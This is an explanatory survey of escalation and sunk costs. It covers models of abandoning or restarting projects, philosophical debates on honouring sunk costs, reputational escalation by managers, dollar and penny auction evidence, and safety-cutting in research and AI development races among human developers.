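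In the simplest version, the firm can see how hard the worker is trying. It should then ask for more effort as the project approaches the target and abandon the project if progress falls too low. With one convenient choice of numbers, the target is 100, completion is worth £100,000, the salvage value is £20,000 and the firm should stop if progress falls to 60. At a progress level of *x* above 60, the project is worth

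£20,000 + £50 × (*x* − 60)²

At 80, for example, it is worth £40,000. The best level of effort is proportional to *x* − 60, so it is about twice as high just below the target as at 80. A setback is therefore a reason to reduce effort, but motivational intensity theory predicts that people will try harder as long as success looks possible.

Bonatti and colleagues then allow the firm to pay a fixed cost and restart with a fresh approach. Their examples are software teams that discard an early version and AI developers who retrain a poorly performing model from scratch. Restarting is better than abandoning the project if the fresh approach is worth more than the cost of restarting plus the salvage value. If a fresh approach would start at 80 in the numerical example, it would be worth £40,000, so the firm should restart rather than quit if restarting costs less than £20,000. In that case, it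 should also give up on the current approach before progress falls to 60, because restarting is worth more than the salvage value.

The choice is harder if the firm can't observe effort. It then has to tie pay to progress, and a worker who dislikes risk will want to be compensated for possible bad luck. This makes effort more expensive, so the firm asks for less of it and gives up sooner. The firm may restart too often if a fresh approach would begin close to the target, since restarting saves it from paying for effort, and too rarely if a fresh approach would still need a lot of work.

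The model can also include a faster way of working that is more likely to cause a breakdown and end the project. The best contract allows it when the project is far from completion but discourages it near completion, when the firm has more to lose.

These results assume that enough effort will always reach the target, so a setback means more work remains, never that the project is impossible. In the version with restarts, the firm also has an endless supply of equally promising approaches, so if restarting is worthwhile at all, the firm never abandons the project. In practice, different approaches often fail for the same reason, so if three have failed, the team should be less confident that a fourth will work. It needs a limit on restarts as well as on attempts.

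### Whether sunk costs can be a reason to continue

In the models so far, past spending matters only because of what it reveals or what it leaves the actor able to do. Some philosophers have argued that past costs can also give people a reason to continue. The case against them has two premises:

1. A reason to choose one option over another must depend on a difference between them.
2. Money already spent is gone whichever option the person chooses.

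Past spending therefore can't be a reason to choose either option. Steele (1996) bases this view on opportunity cost, the idea that the cost of an action is whatever one gives up by taking it. No one can give up money that is already gone, so only avoidable future costs should count.

Robert Nozick argued in *The Nature of Rationality* (1993) that honouring sunk costs can be useful because people often abandon plans that would be good for them. Someone who knows that she hates wasting money can buy an expensive gym membership so that she will feel she has to exercise next month. Her tendency to honour sunk costs gives her some control over her future behaviour. Walton (2002) similarly argues that reasoning from sunk costs can be a rational form of precommitment, which means restricting one's own future choices.

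The best reply is that a useful tendency can still produce bad decisions. The membership may be worth buying because it will make her exercise, but if she is ill next month, having paid for it is no reason to go. The same tendency could keep her in a failing business. If going to the gym today will make it easier to keep her resolutions later, Steele can count that as an ordinary future benefit.

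Nozick's argument also doesn't cover many of the usual examples. Doody's *The Sunk Cost “Fallacy” Is Not a Fallacy* distinguishes buying an opera ticket to make oneself go from buying it as a bet that one will want to go. Only the first purchase is meant to control future behaviour. Britain and France presumably wanted to build Concorde, their supersonic airliner, only if it would be profitable. If so, their investment was a bet, and continuing after the prospects worsened did not carry out their original plan.

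The philosopher Thomas Kelly offers a different defence in *Sunk costs, rationality, and acting for the sake of the past* (2004). He starts from the idea that later events can affect the value and meaning of earlier ones, even though they can't change what happened. If people made sacrifices for a worthwhile goal, someone else can reasonably want those sacrifices not to have been in vain. Achieving the goal would satisfy that wish, so the sacrifices can be part of the reason to continue.

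Crooked Timber's *Sunk Costs* (2004) points out that Kelly mainly defends actions that people usually describe as honouring sunk costs, rather than the practice itself. Someone who cares about redeeming a sacrifice has a present goal that stopping would frustrate. The argument is also more convincing for soldiers' lives than for money. Few people would think eating the more expensive of two identical frozen dinners gives meaning to its price.

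A stronger objection is that only success redeems a sacrifice, and another attempt may fail. Suppose the team with the new method values redeeming each pound it has spent as highly as gaining a new one. After five failures, success would be worth £125,000 to it instead of £100,000, so it should make a sixth attempt and, if that failed, a seventh. After seven failures, its belief that the method works would have fallen to 17%, and even a success worth £135,000 would not justify an eighth. In a war, further attempts also add losses that later leaders may feel they have to redeem.

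Kauppinen, in *Prudence, Sunk Costs, and the Temporally Extended Self* (2020), tries to keep part of Kelly's idea while accepting that caring about sunk costs is irrational. He argues that a past investment isn't sunk if a person can still change what it contributes to their life as someone who pursues goals over time. Years of failed research might become a valuable part of a scientist's career if they lead to a discovery. But they could also become valuable if she uses what she learned in a different project, so Kauppinen's argument doesn't necessarily give her a reason to continue the old one.

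Doody's own defence depends on how people look to others. He notes that losing money isn't enough to make someone feel they ought to continue. Suppose a clerk accidentally gives a customer an opera ticket instead of a $100 note, and the customer notices too late to return it. The customer has lost $100 but feels little pressure to go. People feel that pressure when they chose to buy the ticket, because staying at home would show that they had made a bad bet or changed their mind.

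Doody argues that it can be rational to honour sunk costs, which means continuing with something because of what one has already put into it. Suppose someone buys an opera ticket and later doesn't want to go. Staying home would show that their choices led to a worse result, by their own standards, than other choices would have. Doody calls this diachronic misfortune, and going to the opera hides it. Humans depend on cooperation, so it is reasonable for them to want to seem like good teammates who make sound decisions and know what they want. According to Doody, this can make it rational to go, as long as nothing more important outweighs it.

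Doody considers the objection that this changes the subject. Someone might have a good reason to poke himself in the eye if a stranger paid him, but that wouldn't make poking oneself in the eye rational in general. Similarly, the objection goes, someone who goes to the opera to protect her reputation is acting for that reason rather than honouring sunk costs. In a companion paper, Doody accepts that people should choose whichever available option is best given everything they care about now. Steele could agree, so their remaining disagreement is largely about whether to call such a choice honouring sunk costs.

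### When continuing protects a manager's reputation

A manager who hides a mistake, as Doody's opera-goer does, can waste a company's money rather than just an evening. *Escalation Errors and the Sunk Cost Effect* (Kanodia, Bushman and Dickhaut, 1989) shows how this can happen even if everyone is rational.

In their model, a manager chooses between two projects, only one of which suits the conditions. Some managers know the conditions before they choose. Others have to guess and learn the conditions only after they have started. Talented managers are less likely to have to guess. A manager who guessed wrong can still switch, and the model assumes that the better project would more than repay the cost of switching. But potential employers can see which projects she chose and how they turned out, while only she sees the new information. If she switches, they will know that she learned the conditions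 late and take this as a sign that she is less talented.

Suppose half of all managers are talented, and that 20% of talented managers and 60% of the others have to guess. If everyone who guessed wrong switched, employers would put the chance that a manager was talented at 25% if she had switched and 56% if she had not. If each percentage point is worth £1,000 in future pay, switching costs her about £31,000. She will therefore prefer to stay with the wrong project if switching would otherwise gain her less than that.

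A manager is most tempted to continue when employers pay much more for talent. She is no longer tempted when they can see the same information she does, because she then has nothing to hide, and she is less tempted when they are already almost certain how talented she is. On this account, a famous executive should find it easier to admit a mistake than one who still has to prove herself.

The manager in the formal model runs her own small firm before looking for a job, so she bears the cost of the bad project herself. If an employer bears it instead, she has even less reason to switch. Continuing can then benefit her but hurt the firm, even when the damage to her reputation is small.

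Kanodia and colleagues also suggest how the model could produce what looks like a sunk-cost effect. If learning the truth later is a worse sign of talent, switching will damage a manager's reputation more the later she does it. Spending also grows over time, so she may switch when she has spent little and continue when she has spent a lot, even though she doesn't care about the money already spent.

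*Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (Prendergast and Stole, 1996) shows that concern for reputation can also make managers change course too readily. In the model, managers want to appear to learn quickly. Early in their careers, they exaggerate their response to new information to suggest that their information is accurate. Later they respond too little, because a large change would imply that their earlier information was wrong. So a company that rewards managers for seeming decisive may get hasty changes from new managers and stubbornness from experienced ones.

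These models show that concern for reputation can cause escalation, but not how often it does. Managers who continue a project to hide a mistake have an obvious reason not to admit that motive. Kanodia and colleagues suggest that researchers will find such cases mainly by promising anonymity or by collecting evidence so long afterwards that it can no longer harm anyone's reputation.

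## Contests in which the losers pay too

In a contest, each side sets the other's target, so when one side escalates, the other falls short. Escalation is especially costly when the losers can't recover what they spent, as in a lawsuit, a price war or an arms race.

### The dollar auction, move by move

Shubik's dollar auction is a simple version of this kind of contest. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, and bids rise in steps of five cents. The second-highest bidder also has to pay their last bid but gets nothing.

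Suppose Alice bids 5 cents. Bob bids 10, hoping to gain 90 cents, and Alice bids 15 to avoid losing her 5. They carry on in turn. Once Bob has bid 50 and Alice 55, the auctioneer is sure of a profit, because together they owe $1.05. Eventually Alice reaches 95 and Bob bids 100. If she quits, she loses 95 cents. If she bids 105 and Bob stops, she pays $1.05 for a dollar and loses only 5 cents. So she bids 105, and Bob faces almost the same choice.

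| Who is behind | Own bid | Rival's bid | If they quit | If they bid again and the rival stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 5¢ | 10¢ | Lose 5¢ | Gain 85¢ |
| Alice | 95¢ | $1.00 | Lose 95¢ | Lose 5¢ |
| Bob | $1.00 | $1.05 | Lose $1.00 | Lose 10¢ |
| Alice | $1.05 | $1.10 | Lose $1.05 | Lose 15¢ |
| Alice | $2.95 | $3.00 | Lose $2.95 | Lose $2.05 |

If the rival then stops, a bidder who bids again ends up 90 cents better off than one who quits. The bidder has to pay the earlier bid either way, so bidding again costs another ten cents and wins a dollar. This is as true at $3 as at 5 cents, but once both bids have passed a dollar, each person pays more than the prize is worth.

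Alice compares only what she can still change, so she isn't making a mistake about sunk costs. Her reasoning is weak because it assumes that Bob will stop. If she is prepared to quit next time, another ten cents is worth spending only if there is more than a 10% chance that he stops now.

### What a fixed budget changes

O'Neill (1986), in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction*, worked out how two rational people should bid if each has a fixed amount of money. With $2.50 each, the first bidder should open with 60 cents and the other shouldn't bid at all. The reasoning works backwards from the budget:

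1. A bid of $2.50 wins, because the rival has no money to top it. Someone who has already bid $1.55 would jump to $2.50 if challenged, since another 95 cents would win a dollar.
2. A bid of $1.55 therefore wins against a rival who has bid $1.50 or less. The rival could prevent the jump only by bidding $2.50 first, which would cost at least another dollar.
3. Someone who has bid 60 cents would likewise pay another 95 cents to jump to $1.55. A rival who has bid nothing would have to open with at least $1.55 to prevent this, which is more than the prize is worth.

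The first bidder gets the dollar for 60 cents, and nobody escalates. For other budgets, the opening bid is what remains after subtracting 95 cents from the budget as many times as possible without reaching zero. If each bidder has $2.85, the opening bid is 95 cents, but if each has $2.90, it is only 5 cents.

The two people must have equal budgets and know it, because the answer is so sensitive to the budget. Each must also be able to follow all the reasoning and trust the other to do the same. O'Neill rules out threats and collusion, and assumes that people don't bid when they would be equally well off either way. The solution also fails if Bob is willing to lose a dollar to make Alice lose one too, because an opening bid of 60 cents would no longer deter him.

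Later researchers changed other rules. According to *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction* (Ødegaard and Zheng, 2017), Leininger kept the fixed budget but also studied a version with no minimum bid increment. Rivals can then outbid each other by smaller and smaller amounts, so the price almost stops rising even though neither gives up. Demange kept the budget but gave the bidders private information. Moderate escalation can then be rational because neither bidder knows exactly whom they are facing.

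### Whether endless bidding can be rational

Shubik set no limit on the bids. Lescanne (2011) quotes him in *Rationality and Escalation in Infinite Extensive Games* as saying that an upper limit would produce nothing of general interest. O'Neill's result suggests otherwise, since a limit known to both bidders can prevent escalation altogether.

Without a limit, the reasoning has no last bid to start from. In *On the Rationality of Escalation*, Lescanne and Perrinel (2018) show that sensible people would not necessarily refuse to play in this case. They look for equilibria, sets of plans in which no one can do better by changing only their own plan. Both players abstaining is not an equilibrium, because if Bob plans never to bid, Alice can win the dollar for 5 cents. Lescanne and Perrinel say they had believed it was one until they failed to prove it with proof-checking software.

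Lescanne and Perrinel found two equilibria in the auction. In each, one person always continues and the other always stops, so the auction ends after at most one bid. Escalation happens when the two people act on different equilibria. Alice bids because she expects Bob to stop from now on, and Bob bids because he expects the same of her. Lescanne and Perrinel call this rational because each bid is part of some equilibrium.

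Their notion of rationality places few limits on Alice's beliefs. When she and Bob both escalate, both are wrong about each other's plans at every step, which could not happen in an equilibrium. After Bob has topped her bid 20 times, Alice needs some reason to believe that he is about to stop for good, but the theory does not require her to learn from his earlier bids.

Lescanne and Perrinel don't assign a value to an auction that never ends, so they can't count endless bidding as a loss. But Ødegaard and Zheng assume that people who bid forever pay without limit. Lescanne's conclusion depends on bidders believing that resources are infinite, which no real bidder has good reason to believe.

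In *Bubbles are rational* (2018), Lescanne accepts part of this criticism. He says that people caught in an escalation are instrumentally rational, because they choose well given how they see their situation, but not epistemically rational, because they can't see it from outside. His example is McDonald's libel case against two activists over a leaflet, which the company expected would scare them off. Instead, the activists defended themselves in what became the longest-running case in English history. He cites an estimate that the case cost McDonald's £10 million and the activists £30,000. The company's expectation may have been reasonable at the start, but each further year of resistance was evidence against it.

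### Quitting at a steady rate

People can also keep bidding without misjudging each other, if neither can predict exactly when the other will quit. Ødegaard and Zheng describe such an equilibrium for the auction without a budget. Whoever is behind quits with probability 2δ/*v*, where δ is the step size and *v* is the value of the prize. With five-cent steps and a dollar prize, that is 10%. Another bid then costs ten cents and has a 10% chance of winning a dollar, so it breaks even on average.

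Economists call a similar contest a war of attrition. Each side keeps paying until one of them leaves, and the other gets the prize. Suppose the prize is worth *V*, each side pays *c* a month, and each expects the other to quit at a rate of *h* a month. Staying for a short time d*t* costs *c* d*t* and has a chance *h* d*t* of winning *V*. Each side is indifferent between staying and leaving when

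*hV* = *c*, or *h* = *c*/*V*

The rate is constant because neither the cost nor the prize changes. Past spending is a sunk cost, so it doesn't appear in the formula.

Suppose two companies are fighting a price war that costs each of them £1 million a month, and the market will be worth £20 million to the survivor. Each quits at a rate of 5% a month, so the war ends at a rate of 10% a month and lasts ten months on average. Each company therefore spends an average of £10 million for an even chance of winning £20 million, and gains nothing on average. Their combined spending averages £20 million, the full value of the market.

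Some of these wars cost far more than the average. In 37% of them, the companies together spend more than the market is worth, and in 14% each company alone spends more than that. A steady quitting rate will sometimes leave each company £25 million down in a fight over £20 million without either having made a mistake, so losses of this size don't show that the companies acted irrationally.

The model is less convincing when the rivals value the market differently. If it were worth £40 million to one company and £20 million to the other, the company that valued it more would have to quit at twice the rate, because each company's quitting rate has to keep the other indifferent between staying and quitting. Real companies probably don't behave like that. They also have budgets, so past spending can matter because it leaves them with less money to continue.

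The dollar auction has other equilibria besides the one in which bidders quit at a steady rate. Ødegaard and Zheng found a continuous range of them, in which the auctioneer receives anything from 5 cents to a dollar on average. In the cheapest equilibrium, someone bids 5 cents and nobody tops it, because everyone expects a second bid to start a costly fight. No equilibrium brings in more than a dollar on average, although Shubik had conjectured that some would. Ødegaard and Zheng suggest that real bidders escalate because they fail to coordinate on a cheap equilibrium. That could explain why bidders pay a lot, but it can explain average revenue above a dollar only if they misjudge each other.

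A third bidder can reduce the waste. In the three-way equilibria that Ødegaard and Zheng describe, the bidder in last place keeps trying to overtake the leader until the gap reaches a certain size. Once that bidder gives up, the other two stop immediately, and all three can expect to gain something.

### Dollar auctions in classrooms and laboratories

Teger (1980), in *Too Much Invested to Quit*, studied people playing the dollar auction in laboratories and classrooms, and applied the game to marriages, labour disputes and price wars. Bidders can come to feel that they have put in too much to stop. More recently, Hafenbrädl and Woike, in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, ran experiments with a minimal version of the auction. Most people, including experienced managers, escalated and lost money by bidding too much unless the researchers intervened.

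A single auction that sells a dollar for more than a dollar is weak evidence of bias. If whoever is behind has a 10% chance of quitting at each turn, 39% of auctions with at least two bids will bring in more than a dollar in total, and in 14% someone will bid more than a dollar. But if most people overbid, a constant chance of quitting can't be the whole explanation.

Some bidders may not understand the game. Ødegaard and Zheng note that students can misunderstand the rules, that instructors can explain them misleadingly, and that bidders may not believe they will have to pay. Shubik's own auctions were a poor test of careful reasoning. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) quotes his advice to hold them at a party, with a large crowd in high spirits.

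A better test would measure how often people quit at each level of bidding. If the rate stays constant, the rules alone may explain the escalation. If it falls as people spend more, their past spending may be influencing them.

### Penny auctions

Online penny auctions provided the data for such a test. Each bid costs a nonrefundable fee and adds a little time to a countdown. The last person to bid before the countdown ends wins, and also pays a price that starts at zero and usually rises slightly with each bid. Unlike in the dollar auction, someone who returns after a pause doesn't have to catch up with what the leader has spent.

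Augenblick (2016), in *The Sunk-Cost Fallacy in Penny Auctions*, analysed about 166,000 auctions that Swoopo ran between 2005 and 2009, usually charging 75 cents a bid in the United States. In his model, unbiased bidders bid so that the chance of an auction ending after a bid equals the fee divided by the net value of the prize. For a $150 prize whose price doesn't rise, that chance is 0.5% at every stage, so each 75-cent bid returns 75 cents on average.

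| | Model without bias | Swoopo |
|---|---|---|
| Average paid by all bidders for a $100 prize | At most $100 | About $151 |
| Expected return on a 75-cent bid, early | 75 cents | Close to 75 cents in most auctions |
| Expected return on a 75-cent bid, late | 75 cents | 18 to 24 cents |

Swoopo lost money on slightly more than half its auctions but made an estimated $26 million overall. The value of the prizes is uncertain, because Augenblick used Amazon's prices where he could and the manufacturer's recommended price otherwise. But bidders overpaid even more, relative to the prize's value, when the prize was cash and its value was clear. In more than 2,000 such auctions, they together paid an average of 204% of the sum on offer.

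People might overbid because they like risk, enjoy winning or underestimate the number of rivals. If these tendencies stayed constant, they would raise bidding from the start, but they wouldn't explain why bids became worse value as the auction went on. A growing reluctance to abandon past spending would explain that change.

Augenblick found that people who had placed only a few bids had more than a 10% chance of leaving after the next one, compared with less than 1% for people who had placed hundreds. But people who place hundreds of bids may have been keener from the start, and long auctions could also attract unusually keen bidders.

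To deal with this, he compared the same people in different auctions. When a person's spending in an auction doubled, their chance of leaving after a bid fell by about 1.9 percentage points, almost as large an effect as doubling the net value of the prize. In auctions that didn't allow automatic bidding, the drop was about half as large. Gonçalves and Fonseca (2016), in *Learning through simultaneous play*, also found that people were less likely to leave a penny auction the more bids they had placed in it.

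Money that people had recently spent in other auctions had almost no effect. This counts against the idea that heavy spenders were just in the mood to bid that day, since that mood should have carried over. But unlike in the theatre ticket experiment, no one assigned the spending at random. A person who wanted one camera more than another would spend more on it and be slower to leave, so Augenblick can't rule out that some of the effect comes from changing interest.

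### How much the rules explain

The rules alone can explain why auctions end unpredictably and why some bring in far more than the prize is worth. At Swoopo, bidders without any bias could have spent up to the full value of the prizes, which was roughly two-thirds of what bidders actually paid. In the cash auctions, the share was about half. Sunk costs need not explain all of the rest, since Augenblick estimates that risk-seeking and the pleasure of winning also contributed. In the small group of auctions where the price rose by one cent a bid, people overbid from the beginning, before they had much spending to justify.

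The sunk-cost effect weakened with experience. It was close to zero among people who had placed 30,000 to 60,000 bids. They made a small profit on average, while beginners lost about 60 cents of every 75-cent bid.

Penny auctions survived even as individual bidders learned from experience, probably because new bidders kept arriving. Swoopo's parent company filed for bankruptcy in 2011, but by 2012 QuiBids, which had replaced Swoopo as market leader, was running nearly 17,000 auctions a week, with an estimated weekly profit of $550,000.

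## Races in which falling behind tempts actors to cut safety

In the dollar auction, whoever is behind can take the lead with one more bid, but a company that is behind in a research race may need several successes in a row to overtake its rival, so it has less reason to keep spending. Economists' models of these races mostly predict that the company that is behind will make less effort than the leader. But it can also try to catch up by choosing a riskier method or cutting back on safety, and either may cost it very little.

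### Why laggards often ease off

In the main model of *Racing with Uncertainty* (Harris and Vickers, 1987), the leader of a research race makes more effort than the follower, and efforts rise as the gap between them narrows. *Dynamic R&D Competition* (Grossman and Shapiro, 1987) reports a similar result for a two-stage patent race. The leader does more research than the follower, and both firms increase their efforts if the follower catches up.

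Suppose two companies compete over three stages of research, and the first to win two stages gets a patent worth £20 million. If they win one stage each, they will fight hard over the last, and each can expect to gain about £2 million on average after costs. The company that won the first stage has £18 million at stake in the second, because winning would bring it the patent without an expensive decider. Its rival has only £2 million at stake, because winning would only get it to the decider. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) describes the same incentive in two-match football ties, where the winner of the first match then plays for a larger "effective prize".

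An actor that falls behind may even drop out. According to *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, a follower should leave the race if the leader can be sure of staying ahead until the end. To stay in, the follower must be able to overtake the leader and become the favourite, not just have a fair chance of winning.

People don't follow these models closely. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with uncertainty: a patent race experiment*, tested Harris and Vickers's model in the laboratory and found only limited support for it. Leaders invested no more than followers who were not far behind, and followers did not give up as the gap widened. In some other laboratory contests with a single prize, people who had fallen behind did work less than leaders who had started with the same effort. Falling behind can therefore discourage people, but a small gap may not be enough to do so.

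### Working less and gambling more

*Dynamic Patent Races with Risky Choices* models a race in which the follower invests less than the leader but is more likely to choose a riskier line of research over a safer one that would take the same effort on average. Extra staff cost the follower money whether it wins or loses, but a riskier method may cost no more than a safe one, and its bad results hardly matter to a company that would have lost anyway.

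How much a gamble helps the trailing actor depends on what the leader does. Suppose the trailing actor is 10 points behind before the final stage. Each side can use a safe method, which leaves its score unchanged, or a risky one, which changes its score by a random amount with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 20.

| Choices in the final stage | Laggard's chance of winning |
|---|---|
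| Both play safe | 0% |
| Only one of them gambles | 31% |
| Both gamble, and their results are unrelated | 36% |
| Both gamble, and their results have a correlation of 0.9 | 13% |

If the results of their gambles would be unrelated, the laggard should gamble and the leader should play safe. But two drug companies may be betting on the same biological theory, so that they mostly succeed or fail together. In that case the leader can protect its lead by copying the laggard's gamble, and a laggard that expects this does better by playing safe. Copying helps the leader whenever the correlation between their results is above 0.5.

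Nieken and Sliwka (2010), in *Risk-taking tournaments*, studied this kind of contest in theory and in the laboratory. They found that risk-taking depends crucially on the size of the lead and on the correlation between the outcomes of the contestants' risky strategies. Their subjects mostly behaved as the theory predicted. Being behind can be a good reason to gamble, as it seems to have been for the weightlifters just behind the leaders, but not in every contest.

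### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which a failure harms everyone, unlike the contests above, where a failed gamble hurts only the gambler. The paper is about a race to build the first very powerful AI, but its model can apply to other dangerous technologies.

The race has *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score always wins. Its project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

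Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who succeeds, and a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means differences in skill are large compared with what a team can gain by cutting safety.

Suppose first that everyone knows everyone's capability, and the best team is ahead of the next by a margin Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − Δ. That would give it a successful project with a probability of about *s* − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − *e*)*s* to it. The runner-up therefore holds back as long as

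(1 − *e*)*s* ≥ *s* − Δ, or *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

The leader chooses the highest safety level that still keeps the runner-up from overtaking. This level is Δ/*e*, the lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (*e* = 1) and a lead of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Increasing the lead to 0.8 reduces that chance to 20%. Keeping the lead at 0.3 but halving enmity reduces it to 40%.

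The runner-up makes this race more dangerous without winning it or building anything, because the leader cuts safety to stay ahead. The danger is greatest when the runner-up is close, and a competitor far behind has no effect on it.

If teams know only their own capability, a team with capability *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Weaker teams therefore plan to take fewer precautions, which fits the idea of the desperate laggard. But the most capable team still wins, so the weaker teams' recklessness does no harm. A disaster is most likely when every team is weak, because then the winner is weak too.

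If teams don't even know their own capability, they all choose the same safety level. Cutting it by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *se*. But the team would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

*se*/μ = 1/*n*, or *s* = μ/(*en*)

Again, the maximum is 1. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to several races.

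| Teams | Importance of skill (μ) | Enmity | Risk if teams know no one's capability | Risk if teams know only their own | Risk if teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Greater enmity raises the risk, and so does reducing the importance of skill. Extra teams usually raise it too, but they can lower it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability, because with more teams the winner is less likely to be weak. With full enmity and a μ of 10, going from two teams to five reduces the risk from 1.3% to 0.5%.

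These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions will certainly cause a disaster and that teams can trade safety for speed at a fixed rate. The comparisons between rows are more useful, but some of them depend on the rule that the team with the best score always wins.

### What luck and information change

In real research, a weaker team sometimes gets there first. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model for a race between two states. If their scores are *k*₁ and *k*₂, the chance that state 1 wins is

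P(1 wins) = e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂))

Here e is the constant 2.718…, and *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when *m* is 1 and more than 99% when *m* is 10. Armstrong and colleagues' race is the extreme case, in which any lead guarantees a win.

Emery-Xu and colleagues found that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead does more to determine the winner. When states learn each other's capabilities, they may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Unless the race is very decisive, the first effect is stronger, so the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private. Armstrong and colleagues had warned that more information generally increases the danger, but this seems to apply mainly to very decisive races.

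An imagined shortfall can also push a state to cut safety, when its rival is much further behind than the state thinks. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the atomic bomb, which the United States raced to build during the Second World War partly for fear that Germany would build one first. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear reaction could ignite the atmosphere, and urged delay for more calculations and tests. Albert Einstein, who had supported the effort, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail.

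### Whether the leader or the laggard is more dangerous

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, ask when states deploy a technology before learning how to limit its risks. In their model, a state that is behind can do real damage because it may deploy first. Whether it does depends on how hostile the rivals are and how capable the lagging state is.

Armstrong and colleagues' payoffs are enough to show the main idea. Suppose the leader will succeed safely if the laggard does nothing. If the laggard cuts corners, it wins with probability *w* and causes a disaster with probability *d*. Otherwise, the leader still succeeds. Winning gains the laggard *e*, and a disaster costs it the 1 − *e* that it would have had from the leader's success. It should cut corners if

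*we* > *d*(1 − *e*), or *e* > *d*/(*w* + *d*)

With a 10% chance of winning and a 20% chance of disaster, the laggard should cut corners only if enmity is above 0.67. If it is so far behind that its chance of winning is 2%, enmity would have to be above 0.91.

Stafford and colleagues' results follow this pattern. When rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up, so a close race is more dangerous. When the rivals are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it gambles while it is behind because it dreads losing and has some hope of winning, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

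They also warn that making a technology safer can encourage states to use it. In the example, suppose enmity is 0.5, so the laggard holds back. If better engineering reduces the chance of disaster from 20% to 5%, the laggard should cut corners whenever enmity is above 0.33. It goes ahead, and the actual risk rises from zero to 5%. Further improvements would reduce the risk, because the laggard is already using the technology.

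### An experiment on falling behind

These models describe how rational actors would behave. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave, using a task based on the model in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020). In that model, developers choose between safe and unsafe work in each round of a race. Safe work costs more and is slower, while unsafe work exposes the developer to a personal setback. The prize is a weaker temptation in a long race, because 100 points is worth 20 points a round over five rounds but only one point a round over a hundred.

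In the experiment, pairs of people recruited online acted as rival companies. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. Each earned 1 point if both chose Safe and 2 if both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 points and the safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

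Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which they had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. A winner who chose Unsafe in half the rounds under a 60% maximum faced a 30% risk. The table shows a player's average earnings from making the same choice in every round.

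| Maximum risk | Both always safe | Both always unsafe | Unsafe against a safe rival | Safe against an unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

Among these fixed choices, a player facing the 10% maximum should always choose Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, a player does better by matching the rival. Neither player then gains by switching alone, whether both are safe or both are unsafe, although both would earn much more if both were safe.

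Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions. They expected people to choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's general willingness to gamble to predict unsafe choices. Neither prediction held. From the second round onwards, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both risk levels, and their choices in a separate gambling task didn't predict how they raced.

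The researchers then added the 10% version, in which people chose Unsafe 64% of the time. After correction for multiple comparisons, the difference was only just statistically significant. The researchers also ran the versions at different times and with different people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version, compared with 23% in the 60% version and 43% in the 90% version. In analyses that accounted for nationality and other characteristics, the differences between risk levels were no longer significant.

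The claim in the title comes from exploratory analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The most reliable pattern was that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had chosen it on the last move. In the simpler analyses, the odds were about 2.3 times as high. They may have feared losing ground, but judging by the earnings table, matching an unsafe rival could also be a sensible response. The pattern was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance in an analysis that accounted for some pairs choosing Unsafe more often than others throughout.

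The evidence about falling behind is much less clear. In the most detailed analysis, the effect of falling behind depended on what both players had done in the previous round.

| Previous round | Estimated change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step behind |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 34% higher |
| The player chose Safe and the rival chose Unsafe | 8% higher |
| The player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe | 16% lower |
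| Both chose Unsafe | 19% lower |

The 34% increase is the main statistical support for the title. It was barely significant (*p* = 0.048) when the analysis included each person's first choice, and not significant (*p* = 0.113) when it didn't. It also applies only after rounds in which both players chose Safe, which were a minority. When the researchers estimated a single effect of race position across all situations, they found that players who were ahead chose Unsafe slightly more often, but this difference wasn't significant.

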